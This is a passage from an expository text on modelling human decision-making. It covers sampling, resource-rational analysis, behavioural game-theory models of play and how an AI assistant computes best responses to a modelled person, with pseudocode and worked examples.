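Further samples therefore add little accuracy, and they take time she could spend on the next decision. Suppose each sample takes 0.2 seconds and carrying out a choice takes 2 seconds.

| Samples | Accuracy | Decisions per hour | Right answers per hour | Right minus wrong per hour |
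|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1,800 | 900 | 0 |
| 1 | 58% | 1,636 | 949 | 262 |
| 3 | 61% | 1,385 | 850 | 315 |
| 5 | 63% | 1,200 | 762 | 323 |
| 7 | 65% | 1,059 | 688 | 317 |

A decision-maker should imagine one case before acting if right answers earn money and wrong ones cost nothing, but five if a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns.

These figures hold for one value of *p*, which the person wouldn't know in advance. Vul and colleagues average over all values from 0.5 to 1. Samples are worth less on this average, because they can't help when *p* is 0.5, and the first one is nearly always enough when *p* is close to 1. If there is no penalty for mistakes, the best number of samples is zero or one when acting takes less than 25 times as long as sampling. If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a right answer, one sample is best for ratios below about 10. Vul and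 colleagues think a ratio near 10 is reasonable for laboratory tasks, though they admit this is speculation.

A commuter's ratio of travel time to sampling time would be far higher. With *p* at 0.7, no penalty for mistakes, a half-hour journey and one-second samples, the best number of samples would be 31. The calculation also assumes that finishing one decision sooner lets her start on the next, which is true of pressing buttons in a laboratory but not of a daily trip to work. Vul and colleagues note that mental effort would be another reason to take fewer samples. That could well explain why people don't agonise over their commute, but using this explanation would require measuring the effort.

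### The limit as a line of code

A modeller can add a sample limit to a human model by changing one line. This chooser considers everything that might happen:

```
choose():
    cases = all_cases(belief)       # weighted by probability
    return action with highest average utility over cases
```

To limit her to *k* samples, the modeller replaces the line that defines `cases`:

```
    cases = draw(belief, k)
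```

After a warning on the reliable line, the traveller is still 69% sure that the trains are running. The station is the better choice on average, so in the first version of the program she always goes there. With one sample she goes 69% of the time, and with three, 77%.

Softmax choice with α at 3 gave 76% for the same decision, so an observer would struggle to tell the two models apart on mornings like this. They differ when she knows the trains are running. Every case she imagines is then the same, so with sampling she always takes the better option, even if the train is worth only 1.01 to her. With softmax she would take that train 51% of the time, because softmax produces errors wherever two options are close in value, while sampling produces them only where the person is uncertain.

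There is also a version of sampling that yields a softmax formula. Instead of fixing the number of samples, the person can keep imagining cases until one option is ahead by *T* of them. She then picks the better option with probability

*p*<sup>*T*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*T*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>),

which is softmax choice with the logarithm of each option's probability in place of its utility and *T* in place of α. For *p* = 0.7, a lead of one gives 70%, a lead of two 84% and a lead of three 93%. In this setting α has a psychological meaning, because it measures how big a lead she wants before she acts.

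Someone who decides by imagining a few possible outcomes can easily miss a rare disaster. Vul and colleagues use the example of Russian roulette, played with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver. A person who imagines one outcome misses the bullet five times in six, and a person who imagines three still misses it 58% of the time. In a softmax model, by contrast, people make the worst mistakes least often.

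Vul and colleagues suggest that people might compensate by imagining high-stakes cases more often than their probabilities warrant. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* develops this idea, proposing that a bias towards memorable extremes may be a rational use of limited time. People remember a crash better than their 2,476th safe drive home, and the crash matters more to the decision. Ho and Griffiths explain that concentrating on extremes makes estimates from a few samples less erratic but also biases them. A modeller can represent this by changing how `draw` picks its cases. The modelled person is then much less likely to overlook the bullet, but she may refuse to fly or buy too many lottery tickets.

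### Evidence that people use few samples

Some evidence comes from Griffiths and Tenenbaum's research on everyday predictions, such as how long a cake will take to bake. The median guess was close to the best possible prediction, but individual guesses were spread out much like the actual baking times. We would expect this spread if each participant had based their guess on one or two imagined cakes. If each had calculated the best prediction with a little random error, the guesses would have clustered around it.

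Vul and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a categorisation task. Over 100 people learned to sort objects into two groups and then classified seven test objects. On average, their answers matched a model that weighted every possible sorting rule by its probability. But each person answered as if they had adopted only one or a few rules, and more people seemed to adopt the more probable ones.

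In 2008 Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected that the cake predictions fit the Bayesian model well because they were averaged over many individuals. They showed that a simple heuristic could approximate the model without each participant knowing the full distribution. A person might remember only a couple of cakes and not know how baking times vary in general. In their view, behaviour that can be explained with only two samples per person is different in kind from Bayesian inference.

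In a program, the two accounts differ in where the modeller puts the draw. If it is inside `choose`, the person imagines new cases each time and her errors vary from day to day. If it is outside, like the `habit` variable in the traveller's first program, she makes the same error every day. An assistant could learn a constant error after a few mornings and might correct it by telling her the facts, but it couldn't anticipate errors that change daily.

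Vul and colleagues asked people for several guesses at the price of products such as diamond rings. Each person's guesses varied much less than real prices do, while the variation between people was closer to that of real prices. This could mean that individuals know only a few prices, or that they know many but reuse the first few they thought of. Other experiments support the second explanation. A person's guesses are less alike when more time passes between them, and when the person has a smaller working memory. Both results would be hard to explain if people knew very little.

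If thinking takes time and effort, people should also take more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this using 25 published studies in which participants repeatedly predicted which of two options would pay. People in such tasks often choose each option about as frequently as it pays, as a person who took one sample would. For each study, Vul and colleagues estimated the number of samples that would produce the participants' choices and calculated how much more a participant could earn by always picking the better option. The logarithms of these two quantities had a correlation of 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81).

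The relationship is fairly clear, given how much the studies differed in other ways. But it isn't evidence for sampling over softmax, because a softmax chooser with a fixed α would also become more accurate as the stakes rose.

### Choosing what to think about

A person can also choose which thoughts to have. Ho and Griffiths describe thinking as a series of mental actions, each of which takes some time or effort and provides some information. At each point, the person either continues thinking or stops and acts. This problem has the same form as planning a journey, so a modeller can solve it with the same methods, treating what the person currently knows as the state and each thought as a move.

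In one study, people chose between three snacks while a camera tracked their gaze. They looked longer at the snacks they valued more. The researchers modelled each moment of looking as a noisy reading of a snack's value. Further readings of an unappealing snack are unlikely to change the choice, so if looking takes effort, a person should spend her time on the snacks she might still choose, as the participants did.

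Lieder and Griffiths review research that applied this approach to planning. People achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they took, and their individual planning steps agreed with the best strategy about 55% of the time. The two figures are compatible because several steps are often nearly as good as the best one. The second figure is more relevant to predicting people, and it shows that the best strategy leaves many individual steps unexplained. The analysis did correctly predict how people's planning would differ between environments and that they would settle for less as they gathered more information.

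A more impressive test involved a strategy that nobody had described before. Participants chose between bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. They knew the probability of each colour, but the payoffs were hidden in a grid, and they had to click a cell to see its payoff. Lieder and colleagues used a computer to search for the best way to use the clicks. When the stakes were low and one colour was very likely, the best strategy was to look only at the payoffs for that colour and take the first bet that paid enough. A follow-up experiment confirmed that people use this strategy specifically on the problems for which it is best.

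Here the researchers derived the prediction from the theory before anyone had seen the behaviour, so they couldn't have adjusted their assumptions to fit it. But the grid makes the task unusually easy to analyse. Researchers can see each click and measure what a person gives up to make it, whereas they can't see someone's thoughts as she decides how to get to work, or know what she gives up by thinking them.

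People can also save effort by simplifying the problem. In a model that Lieder and Griffiths discuss, the economist Gabaix derives which features of a situation a person should attend to. A feature deserves more attention if it varies a lot, has a large effect on the value of the options, and is easy to check. The person assumes a default value for everything else. Icard and Goodman similarly found that, when reasoning from causes, it is often best to ignore all but the one to three most relevant variables.

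The modeller would replace a variable in the traveller's program, such as how crowded the train is, with a constant. The traveller would then take the train as usual on the morning of a football final, even though she dislikes crowds and knows about the match. An observer who assumed that she had thought about the crowd would wrongly conclude that she didn't mind it.

### Judging a new game

In *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024) studied how people evaluate a game they have never played. They designed 121 variants of noughts and crosses, with different boards and rules. In one, four in a row wins but diagonals don't count, and in another the first player places two pieces on the opening move. The 484 participants each saw ten variants and had to think about each for at least a minute. Some estimated the chances of a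 first-player win and of a draw, and others rated how much fun the game would be.

The researchers' program nests a simple player inside a simple judge:

```
judge(game):
    repeat 20 times:
        limit   = uniform_draw(1 to number of squares)
        outcome = play(game, limit)      # unfinished games count as draws
    return average outcome
```

In `play`, both sides score each empty square and choose one by softmax. Squares score higher if they are near the centre, extend the player's own longest row or block the opponent's. When three in a row wins, completing the row adds 2⁴ = 16 to a square's score, while blocking the opponent's row adds 2³ = 8. The simulated players therefore nearly always take an available win, but they never plan a sequence of moves.

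The program's predictions accounted for 86% of the variation between games in people's average estimates of the first player's payoff. Programs that used random players or searched deeply did much worse. The deep-search programs made overconfident predictions, whereas people gave graded answers and made systematic mistakes. Hardly anyone cleared the optional practice board more than five times.

This is good evidence that people judge new games by imagining shallow play, but much weaker evidence about how many games they imagine. Zhang and colleagues compared the average human judgement with the average of 20 simulated judges who each played 20 partial games. In expectation, 400 judges with one game each would give the same average, so the fit can't show that an individual imagines 20 games. Mozer and colleagues made the same point about cakes. The participants also judged whole games without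 playing them against anyone, so the study doesn't test whether `play` predicts real moves.

The researchers chose their player's scoring rules from intuition and earlier research, rather than deriving the player from the effort that thinking takes. They leave open whether the model counts as resource-rational. The result supports a particular account of how people limit their thinking, but not the claim that they do so in the best way.

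### Can any behaviour be made to look rational?

The main objection to this approach is that the modeller has too much freedom. If a modeller can choose the person's prior beliefs, her utilities and the penalty the model puts on her thinking after seeing what she does, some choice of these will make almost any behaviour optimal, so calling it rational adds nothing to a description of what she did. Jones and Love (2011), Bowers and Davis (2012), and Marcus and Davis (2013) raised objections of this kind to Bayesian models of the mind.

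Suppose, for example, that the traveller obeys every warning on the reliable line. Under the values in the earlier table, ignoring the phone gives a better result and takes less time and attention, so the effort of reading it can't explain her behaviour. But if the modeller decides that she hates being stranded and lowers the value of a closed line from 0 to −2, obeying the phone is worth 1.61 and always going to the station is worth 1.60. This one change makes her behaviour resource-rational.

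The number of samples is just as adjustable. With *p* at 0.7 and no penalty for mistakes, one sample is best if acting takes about 6 to 33 times as long as sampling, three are best at 34 to 55 times, and five at 55 to 81 times. Nobody can time a mental sample directly, so a modeller could defend one, three or five samples as optimal.

Lieder and Griffiths say that traditional rational models can vary the prior, the data and the utility function, and that their own method, resource-rational analysis, can also vary the available mental resources and the costs of using them. They see this as an advantage because resources and costs plausibly change as a child grows up or a person falls ill. A critic would reply that two more adjustable quantities make it easier to fit any behaviour.

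One of their replies is that they are offering a method for generating hypotheses about how the mind works, and don't claim that it is resource-rational. They think it is too early to say how close people come to the ideal. The method has produced useful hypotheses, including the strategy for the urn bets. But this reply is of limited use to somebody analysing a game, who needs accurate predictions rather than hypotheses to test.

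A better reply is that researchers can separately measure how much time and effort thinking takes. Lieder and Griffiths favour combining their method with detailed theories of the mind's basic operations, which psychologists have built partly by timing those operations. A modeller who knows from other tasks how long a person needs to recall a fact or compare two numbers can no longer choose those figures to suit the result.

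People's behaviour can also depart from the framework's predictions. In experiments where people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, researchers have calculated how long a person should watch to earn the most per minute. People watch for longer than that, which is surprising given the common view that they think too little. A modeller could explain this away by assuming that people especially dislike errors, but that assumption would also imply predictions that other experiments could test.

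The assumption that the traveller hates being stranded can be tested too. Suppose her phone is dead and she must choose between driving to work and taking the line that runs 70% of the time. If finding the line closed is worth 0 to her, going to the station is worth 1.40 and she should go. If it is worth −2, going is worth only 0.80, less than the car, so she should drive. Her choice is therefore evidence about whether the modeller's adjustment describes her or only protects the theory from contrary evidence.

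Predicting new cases in this way answers the objection that a model can fit anything, provided that the modeller fixes every setting beforehand, but it can't show that the mind optimises. A traveller who obeys her phone because her mother did would pass many of the same tests as one who had learned that obeying it was worth the effort. An analyst who only wants to predict a traveller's behaviour can ignore this difference until her circumstances change. If the line improves, the resource-rational traveller will eventually stop obeying the phone, but the other may not.

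In a game, circumstances change because the other player reacts. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that their formulation describes a person facing a problem set by nature, and that other people's strategies are part of the environment that person must adapt to. They see no fundamental obstacle to extending the formulation to cover these strategies, and expect to derive models of strategic play from the same trade-off between accuracy and effort. More recently, in *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, Collins, Wong and colleagues observe that theories of rational action still often require much more time and computation than people have. They suggest that people may cope partly by assuming that their partners' memory and effort are limited too.

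## Models of how people play against others

Behavioural game theorists usually write a short rule for how people play, with a few adjustable numbers, and fit it to choices from experiments, rather than deriving a person's limits from the effort of thinking. They start from Nash equilibrium, which assumes that players hold correct beliefs and respond perfectly to them. Goeree and Holt (1999) report in *Stochastic game theory* that relaxing these two assumptions gives much better explanations of people's first moves and of how their play changes with experience.

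### Noisy players with correct beliefs

Quantal response equilibrium, which the economists McKelvey and Palfrey proposed in 1995, keeps the correct beliefs and relaxes the perfect responses. Each player makes a softmax choice against what the other players really do, including their mistakes. If π<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*) is the probability that player *i* takes action *a*, and π<sub>−*i*</sub> stands for the other players' probabilities, then

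π<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*) = exp(α × EU<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*; π<sub>−*i*</sub>)) / Σ exp(α × EU<sub>*i*</sub>(*b*; π<sub>−*i*</sub>)),

where the sum runs over all of the player's actions *b*. Every player has an equation like this, and each player's probabilities determine the others' expected utilities. A solution is a fixed point, meaning a set of probabilities that the equations turn back into itself. In the meeting game, the softmax friends' reasoning levelled off at 0.93, which is a fixed point of this kind.

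The standard demonstration uses matching pennies. The row player chooses Top or Bottom while the column player chooses Left or Right, and their payoffs are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

The row player wants Top and Left or Bottom and Right, and the column player wants one of the other two outcomes. A predictable player would lose, so in the only Nash equilibrium each player chooses each option with probability one half.

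Now raise the row player's payoff for Top and Left from 80 to 320. Most people would expect her to choose Top more often, but in the Nash equilibrium she still chooses it half the time. Her probabilities have to keep the column player indifferent between Left and Right, and his payoffs haven't changed. He is the one who adjusts, and he now chooses Left with the probability *q* that makes her indifferent:

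320*q* + 40(1 − *q*) = 40*q* + 80(1 − *q*),

which gives *q* = 1/8.

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had people play such games once. They also tried a version in which the row player's payoff for Top and Left was only 44. This program calculates the quantal response equilibrium for each version:

```
quantal_equilibrium():
    top, left = 0.5, 0.5
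    repeat until neither changes:
        top  = halfway from top  to softmax_row(left)
        left = halfway from left to softmax_column(top)
    return top, left
```

The program moves only halfway at each step because full steps can send the two players round in a cycle. The table gives its results for α = 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration.

| Row player's payoff for Top and Left | Top: Nash | Top: quantal | Top: observed | Left: Nash | Left: quantal | Left: observed |
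|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 50% | 48% | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 82% | 96% | 12.5% | 22% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 36% | 8% | 91% | 64% | 80% |

Nash equilibrium predicts choices well in the symmetric game and fairly well for the column players, but it predicts the row players' choices badly in the other two games. The quantal version shifts the predictions for row players in the right direction, but not far enough. In the second game, no value of α raises the predicted frequency of Top above about 85%, because the model assumes that the column player correctly anticipates how often the row player chooses Top. He therefore chooses Right more often, which makes Top less attractive to her.

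In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) found that a quantal response equilibrium with risk-averse players explained the results of a variety of matching pennies games very well.

### Players who stop after a few steps

Level-k models relax the other assumption, that beliefs are correct. A level-0 player follows some simple rule without thinking about anyone else, and is often assumed to choose at random. A level-1 player makes the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes the best response to level-1 players, and so on.

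The usual example is a guessing game. Everyone picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In a large group, where one guess hardly affects the average, a level-k player is a short program:

```
guess(k):
    if k == 0: return uniform_draw(0 to 100)
    return 2/3 * average of guess(k - 1)
```

Level-0 guesses average 50, so a level-1 player guesses two-thirds of that, 33. A level-2 player expects 33 and guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. The target cannot exceed 67, two-thirds of the maximum guess of 100, so there is no reason to guess higher. If nobody does, the target cannot exceed 44, and the argument repeats until only the equilibrium guess, 0, is left. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, count 11 steps to reach it. People typically guess far above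 0.

It is odd for a level-3 player to think that everyone else stops at exactly level 2. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong published in 2004, she expects a mixture of all the lower levels. Only the last line of the program changes:

```
    return 2/3 * average of guess(random level below k)
```

Camerer and his co-authors assume that players' levels follow a Poisson distribution. If its mean is 1.5, there are three level-1 players for every two at level 0. A level-2 player then expects an average of 40 and guesses 27, and a level-3 player guesses 24. Extra steps of reasoning change the guess much less than in the level-k model, because a high-level player still allows for level-0 players.

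Either model can replace the best response with a softmax choice. In matching pennies with α at 0.05, a level-1 row player expects the column player to choose Left half the time, and almost always chooses Top when Top can pay 320. A level-2 column player expects this and chooses Left 12% of the time. If both players are at level 2, the model predicts 99.8% for Top and 12% for Left, compared with the observed 96% and 16%. When the payoff is 44, it predicts 29% and 70%, compared with the observed 8% and 80%. All four predictions are closer to the observed values than those of the quantal equilibrium with the same α.

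Deeper reasoning would make the model fit worse. In the 320 game, row players at levels 3 and 4 choose Top about half the time, those at levels 5 and 6 again choose it almost always, and this cycle continues indefinitely at higher levels. Zhu and colleagues point out that, in general, softmax players need not approach a quantal response equilibrium as their depth of reasoning increases.

### What each player assumes about the others

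A modeller can write all of these models as one program calling another, as in the nested programs for the two friends and the islanders. The models differ in what players believe about each other. In a quantal response equilibrium, everyone is right about how often the others take each action. Level-k players all think that the others reason exactly one step less than they do, so they can't all be right. Players in a cognitive hierarchy are right about the relative proportions of the levels below them but assume that nobody else reasons as far as they do.

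The two friends have beliefs like those of level-k players, but they keep their slight preference for the first bar at every depth and condition on their choices matching. A level-k player above level 0 considers only the payoffs and what she expects the other player to do.

The level-0 rule therefore affects the predicted behaviour of every higher level. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) emphasises that anyone using such a model must first commit to a level-0 rule. If level-0 players in the guessing game favoured high numbers and averaged 70, level-1 players would guess 47 and level-2 players 31. An observer who assumed an average of 50 would then infer that a player who guessed 31 had reasoned slightly more than one step, when the player had reasoned two.

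### Tests on many games

Someone who already knows the results can pick an example, such as matching pennies, to favour almost any model. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore compared models on data pooled from earlier experiments, in work that includes *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013). The data covered about 140 games, judging by how Zhu and colleagues compare it with their own collection. The quantal cognitive hierarchy model, in which players make softmax choices against a mixture of lower-level players, predicted people's choices best.

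Zhu and colleagues used a computer to generate 2,416 games, each with two actions per player and payoffs from 1 to 50 cents. In late 2023, 4,673 people in the United States each played 20 of these games, with a new opponent every time and no feedback until the end, so every decision was a first attempt at an unfamiliar game. The study left out games whose only equilibrium is random play, such as matching pennies.

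Each model predicted the share of people who would choose each row in games it had not been fitted to. The researchers scored the models by "completeness", which is 0% for predicting an even split every time and 100% for matching a neural network that took the payoffs directly as input. The last column of the table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated here from the mean squared errors in the study's 2024 preprint.

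| Model | Completeness | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0% | 29.6 |
| Nash equilibrium | 22% | 40.3 |
| Level 1, softmax, risk aversion | 82% | 14.8 |
| Quantal response equilibrium, risk aversion, separate belief about the opponent's noise | 86% | 13.5 |
| Level 2, with the same additions | 86% | 13.5 |
| Level 2, with a network setting both noise parameters for each game | 96% | 10.4 |
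| The same, with the network also setting the mix of levels | 97% | 9.8 |
| Neural network alone | 100% | 8.5 |

Nash equilibrium had a larger typical error than predicting an even split. It often predicts that everybody will choose the same row, which is a large error when a third of them don't. Its score is above zero only because the researchers based the score on how much of the variation between games the model explained and ignored the size of its errors.

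The neural network made the best predictions, and it may have had little room to improve. Only about 39 people played each game, so chance would move the observed share of players choosing a row by about 6.6 percentage points from its true value. This sampling error accounts for more than half of the network's squared error of 0.0073. However, the network has over 180,000 adjustable weights, and they don't explain why anyone chose a row.

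Comparing the fixed models shows that beliefs about the other player's mistakes matter. The level-2 model scored 79% when players' own noise had to equal the noise they expected from their opponents, and 86% when the two could differ. The comparison doesn't settle whether people stop after a few steps of reasoning or reach a noisy equilibrium, since both accounts scored 86%.

### When the game is harder

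The improvement from 86% to 96% came from replacing fixed noise parameters with a network that sets them for each game. In this version, a person choosing a row is still a readable program:

```
choose_row(payoffs):
    own, theirs = network(payoffs)       # two values of alpha
    column = softmax(theirs, their payoffs against a random row)
    return softmax(own, my payoffs against column)
```

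The network sets how reliably people respond in a given game, and the remaining lines determine what they respond to. Zhu and colleagues found that variation in the player's own α mattered more than variation in the α she attributed to her opponent. Letting the depth of reasoning vary as well added only one point. On this evidence, people differ from game to game mainly in how reliably they find their best response, and much less in how many steps they reason.

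Players' own α averaged 9.28, while the α they attributed to their opponents averaged 1.09, so people played as though others chose far more randomly than they themselves did. This makes depth of reasoning harder to measure, because a level-2 player who thinks her opponent is nearly random will act almost exactly like a level-1 player. An analyst can therefore mistake a low opinion of the opponent for shallow reasoning.

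One of the researchers' example games illustrates what makes a payoff table difficult. The person gets 17 or 30 from row A and 34 or 15 from row B, depending on which column the opponent chooses. The rows average 23.5 and 24.5, so someone who expects the opponent to choose at random has little reason to prefer either. But if the person picks A, the opponent gets 20 from the first column and 7 from the second, and if she picks B, he gets 2 from either. He therefore never does worse by choosing the first column. If she works this out, she can pick B and get 34.

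The researchers measure one part of this difficulty, which they call excess dissimilarity. They average the gaps between the rows in each column and subtract the gap between the rows' averages, which here gives (17 + 15)/2 − 1 = 15. The result would be 0 if one row were better in both columns, because the person would have nothing to trade off.

In the preprint, Zhu and colleagues found that choices were also noisier when the equilibrium took more steps to find, when the person's own payoffs varied more, and when her highest possible payoff was larger relative to her opponent's. Choices were less noisy when an equilibrium gave both players the most they could get, as train and ticket do in the travel game. Together, features like these accounted for 33% of the variation in the player's own α but only 2% of the variation in the α she attributed to others.

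The researchers combined the features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new participants. People took longer over games that scored higher on the index and felt less sure of their choices in them. These correlations were real but weak (0.23 and 0.24), so the index captures only some of what makes a game hard.

### Carrying the numbers to another game

An analyst rarely has data from the game a person is about to play, so fitted parameters are useful only if they also hold in other games. On the 500 new games, a level-2 model with fixed parameters from the main experiment explained 81% of the variation in choices, and a version in which a network set the noise and depth explained 91%. Both did slightly better than they had on unseen games within the main experiment. This is encouraging, but the same procedure generated both sets of games, and both groups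 of participants came from the same online platform.

The matching pennies results show that an α estimated in one case may not carry over to a less similar one. Given how the row players chose, an α of 0.045 reproduces the column players' choices in the 320 game and 0.041 reproduces them in the 44 game, so one value would fit both. Reproducing the row players' choices requires an α of 0.28 in the 320 game and 0.51 in the 44 game. An analyst who estimated α from the column players and applied it to the row players in the 320 game would predict Top 62% of the time instead of the observed 96%. One possible explanation is that the row players underestimated how predictable their opponents were, as Zhu and colleagues' participants seem to have done.

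Attitudes to risk may carry over from one game to another better than noise does. Goeree and colleagues found that their estimates of risk aversion were stable across matching pennies games and close to estimates from auctions and from choices between lotteries. That would make sense if risk aversion is a trait of the person, while noise depends on how hard she finds the game.

A model's errors in one class of game are also not directly comparable with its errors in another. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) therefore ranks models separately within each class it tests: market entry, guessing, bargaining and the centipede game, in which players take turns deciding whether to end the game. Its own model, the Quantal Hierarchy, had the best overall rank. Such a ranking helps an analyst choose a model but does not show how large the model's errors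 will be in a new kind of game.

In repeated games, a model must predict a player's plan as well as single moves. The classic example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, apply level-k reasoning to players' strategies for the whole game and their beliefs about others' strategies.

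### When the opponent is a machine

Participants in Zhu and colleagues' experiments knew they were playing other people. If people hold different beliefs about machines than about other people, a model fitted to games between people could fail in a game against an AI system, even with identical payoffs.

Barak and Costa-Gomes tested this with 72 university students, who played the guessing game in groups of three for a prize of £3. Each student guessed once against two other students and once against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Only 4.2% of the students guessed 0 against people, while 15.3% (11 students) did so against the models. Six of those 11 said that a language model could reason its way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone could share the prize.

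All the students played against people first, so some of the difference could come from having had longer to think. In three of the four sessions, they had already tried several versions of the game before making the guess that the researchers used for play against people. In those sessions, the difference between the averages fell to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant. The share of guesses that were 0 still rose from 5.6% to 16.7%, but with 54 students the increase was only marginally significant.

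The students who expected the models to play in a sophisticated way were wrong. Both models, early versions now long out of date, had guessed 50. Any lower number beats two guesses of 50, so guessing 0 did no better than guessing 49. A designer who assumed that people understood their machine opponent would have misread the students' guesses.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people seem to trust a machine more than a person. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports an experiment in which players could exchange messages in every round. They cooperated about 8 percentage points more with an AI than with a person. The most common strategy against people was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. It was used by 40% of players against people and by none against the AI. The most common strategy against the AI was to cooperate unconditionally, which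 40% of players did, compared with 15% against people.

The AI's behaviour, as well as its identity, could explain some of this. A tit-for-tat player whose partner never defects has nothing to retaliate against, so her choices look the same as unconditional cooperation. Her messages don't reliably show what she would have done, because players in the experiment carried out their threats of punishment only about half the time when their partner defected.

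To separate the effects of people's beliefs about an opponent from the effects of its behaviour, an experimenter has to vary the two independently, as the experiment in *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) did. Participants faced another person, an AI that imitated or an AI that optimised. Some were told only that they had "an opponent", some that it was an AI, and some that it was equally likely to be either of two particular types. People competed harder against an opponent described as human and held back against one described as an optimising machine. Because everyone in a session received the same treatment, other differences between sessions could have affected the result.

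In a program, the description would change what the person assumes about her opponent:

```
guess_against(label):
    depth = attributed_depth(label)      # for example, greater for "AI"
    return 2/3 * average of guess(depth)
```

This could represent the students who guessed 0 because they expected a language model to reason further than a person, but not those who expected the models to cooperate. It also doesn't explain the extra cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, since expecting a cleverer opponent gives a player no obvious reason to trust it. A modeller would also need to represent what the person thinks the machine is trying to achieve. Those beliefs will probably change as AI systems change and people get used to them, so the modeller would have to keep measuring the beliefs.

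## The machine's best response to the modelled person

Once a designer has a human model, the machine can choose an action by running the model against each thing it could do and averaging the payoffs. Let *b*(θ) be the probability that the machine gives to a person with properties θ, meaning her aims, biases and noise parameter. The value of a machine action *r* is then

V(*r*) = Σ<sub>θ</sub> *b*(θ) Σ<sub>*h*</sub> P(*h* | θ, *r*) × U(*h*, *r*; θ),

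where *h* runs over the person's possible actions, P is the human model's prediction and U is the machine's payoff. The best response is the action with the highest V. As a program:

```
best_response():
    for each machine action:
        value = average over many runs of:
            person = draw(belief)                # aims, biases, alpha
            reply  = human_model(person, action)
            payoff(person, reply, action)
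    return the action with the highest value
```

The machine's best response depends on its whole belief about the person, not just the most likely description of them. Suppose the travel assistant gives probability 0.6 to the traveller being a habitual driver, who takes the train 10% of the time, and 0.4 to her being someone who takes it 90% of the time. Her overall probability of taking the train is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42, which is above the threshold of 1/3, so the ticket is the better choice. If the assistant used only the more likely description, it would treat her as a habitual driver and reserve parking instead.

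### What the person knows about the machine's choice

The line that calls `human_model` passes it the machine's action. How the model should use that action depends on what the person can see or guess. If she decides how to travel without seeing or thinking about the booking, the model ignores the action, so her probability of taking the train is the same whatever the assistant does.

If the assistant sends the traveller a confirmation before she leaves, she can react to it. With α at 1, a softmax traveller who has a ticket takes the train 88% of the time, so the ticket is worth 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 to the assistant. A traveller with a parking space drives 73% of the time, so the space is worth 0.73. The assistant should buy the ticket, even if she would probably have driven without the message, because the message changes what she does.

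*Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a household example. A robot can cook, which is worth 1 to it, or help a person take out the trash. If they do the job together, each gets 2. If she tries it alone she gets 0, and she can always get 1 by calling in outside help. In one equilibrium they work together, and in the other the robot cooks and she calls for help. If the robot commits to helping and she can see this, her best response is to join in. Helping is still the robot's better choice if she makes a softmax choice with any α above 0, because she then joins in more than half the time and helping is worth more than 1 to the robot on average.

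The same calculation works for a machine whose payoffs differ from the person's. Suppose a customer values an item at 10, a sales agent names a whole-number price, and the item costs the agent nothing. A perfectly rational customer would buy at 9. A softmax customer with α at 1 buys 73% of the time at a price of 9 and 88% of the time at a price of 8, so the agent earns an average of 6.58 at the higher price and 7.05 at the lower one. The agent's more accurate model of the customer benefits her here, but only because the lower price happens to be more profitable.

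A machine may also have to learn the person's aims while she reacts to it. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) notes that earlier work on people who respond imperfectly to a machine's policy assumed the machine already knew their payoffs.

### When the person predicts the machine

If the traveller can't see the booking but tries to guess it, her program has to contain a model of the assistant, and the assistant's program contains a model of her. As in the meeting game, a depth limit ends the recursion:

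```
person(depth):
    if depth == 0: expected = first_guess
    else:          expected = machine(depth - 1)
    return softmax(alpha, payoffs against expected)

machine(depth):
    return best response to person(depth)
```

Suppose α is 3 and she first guesses that a ticket and a parking space are equally likely. At depth 0 she takes the train 82% of the time, so the assistant buys a ticket. At depth 1 she expects the ticket and takes the train 99.8% of the time. The assistant still buys a ticket, so greater depths give the same result. But if she first guesses that the ticket has only a 20% chance, she takes the train 23% of the time at depth 0, and the assistant reserves parking. At depth 1 she expects the parking space and drives 95% of the time.

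Both outcomes are fixed points. The first guess determines which one they reach, and the tipping point is a 26% chance of a ticket. An analyst who solves directly for a fixed point instead of setting a depth limit finds both and still has to choose between them. A real assistant's simplest remedy is to message the traveller so that she no longer has to guess.

### Assistance games

The assistant's payoffs are supposed to equal the traveller's, but only she knows what they are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a class of games for this situation, which later researchers call assistance games. Each game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how the state changes, and a set of possible aims θ. The starting state and the aims are drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the person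 sees the aims. At each step both players observe the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward *R*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; θ), where *s* is the state and *a*<sub>H</sub> and *a*<sub>R</sub> are the actions of the person and the machine.

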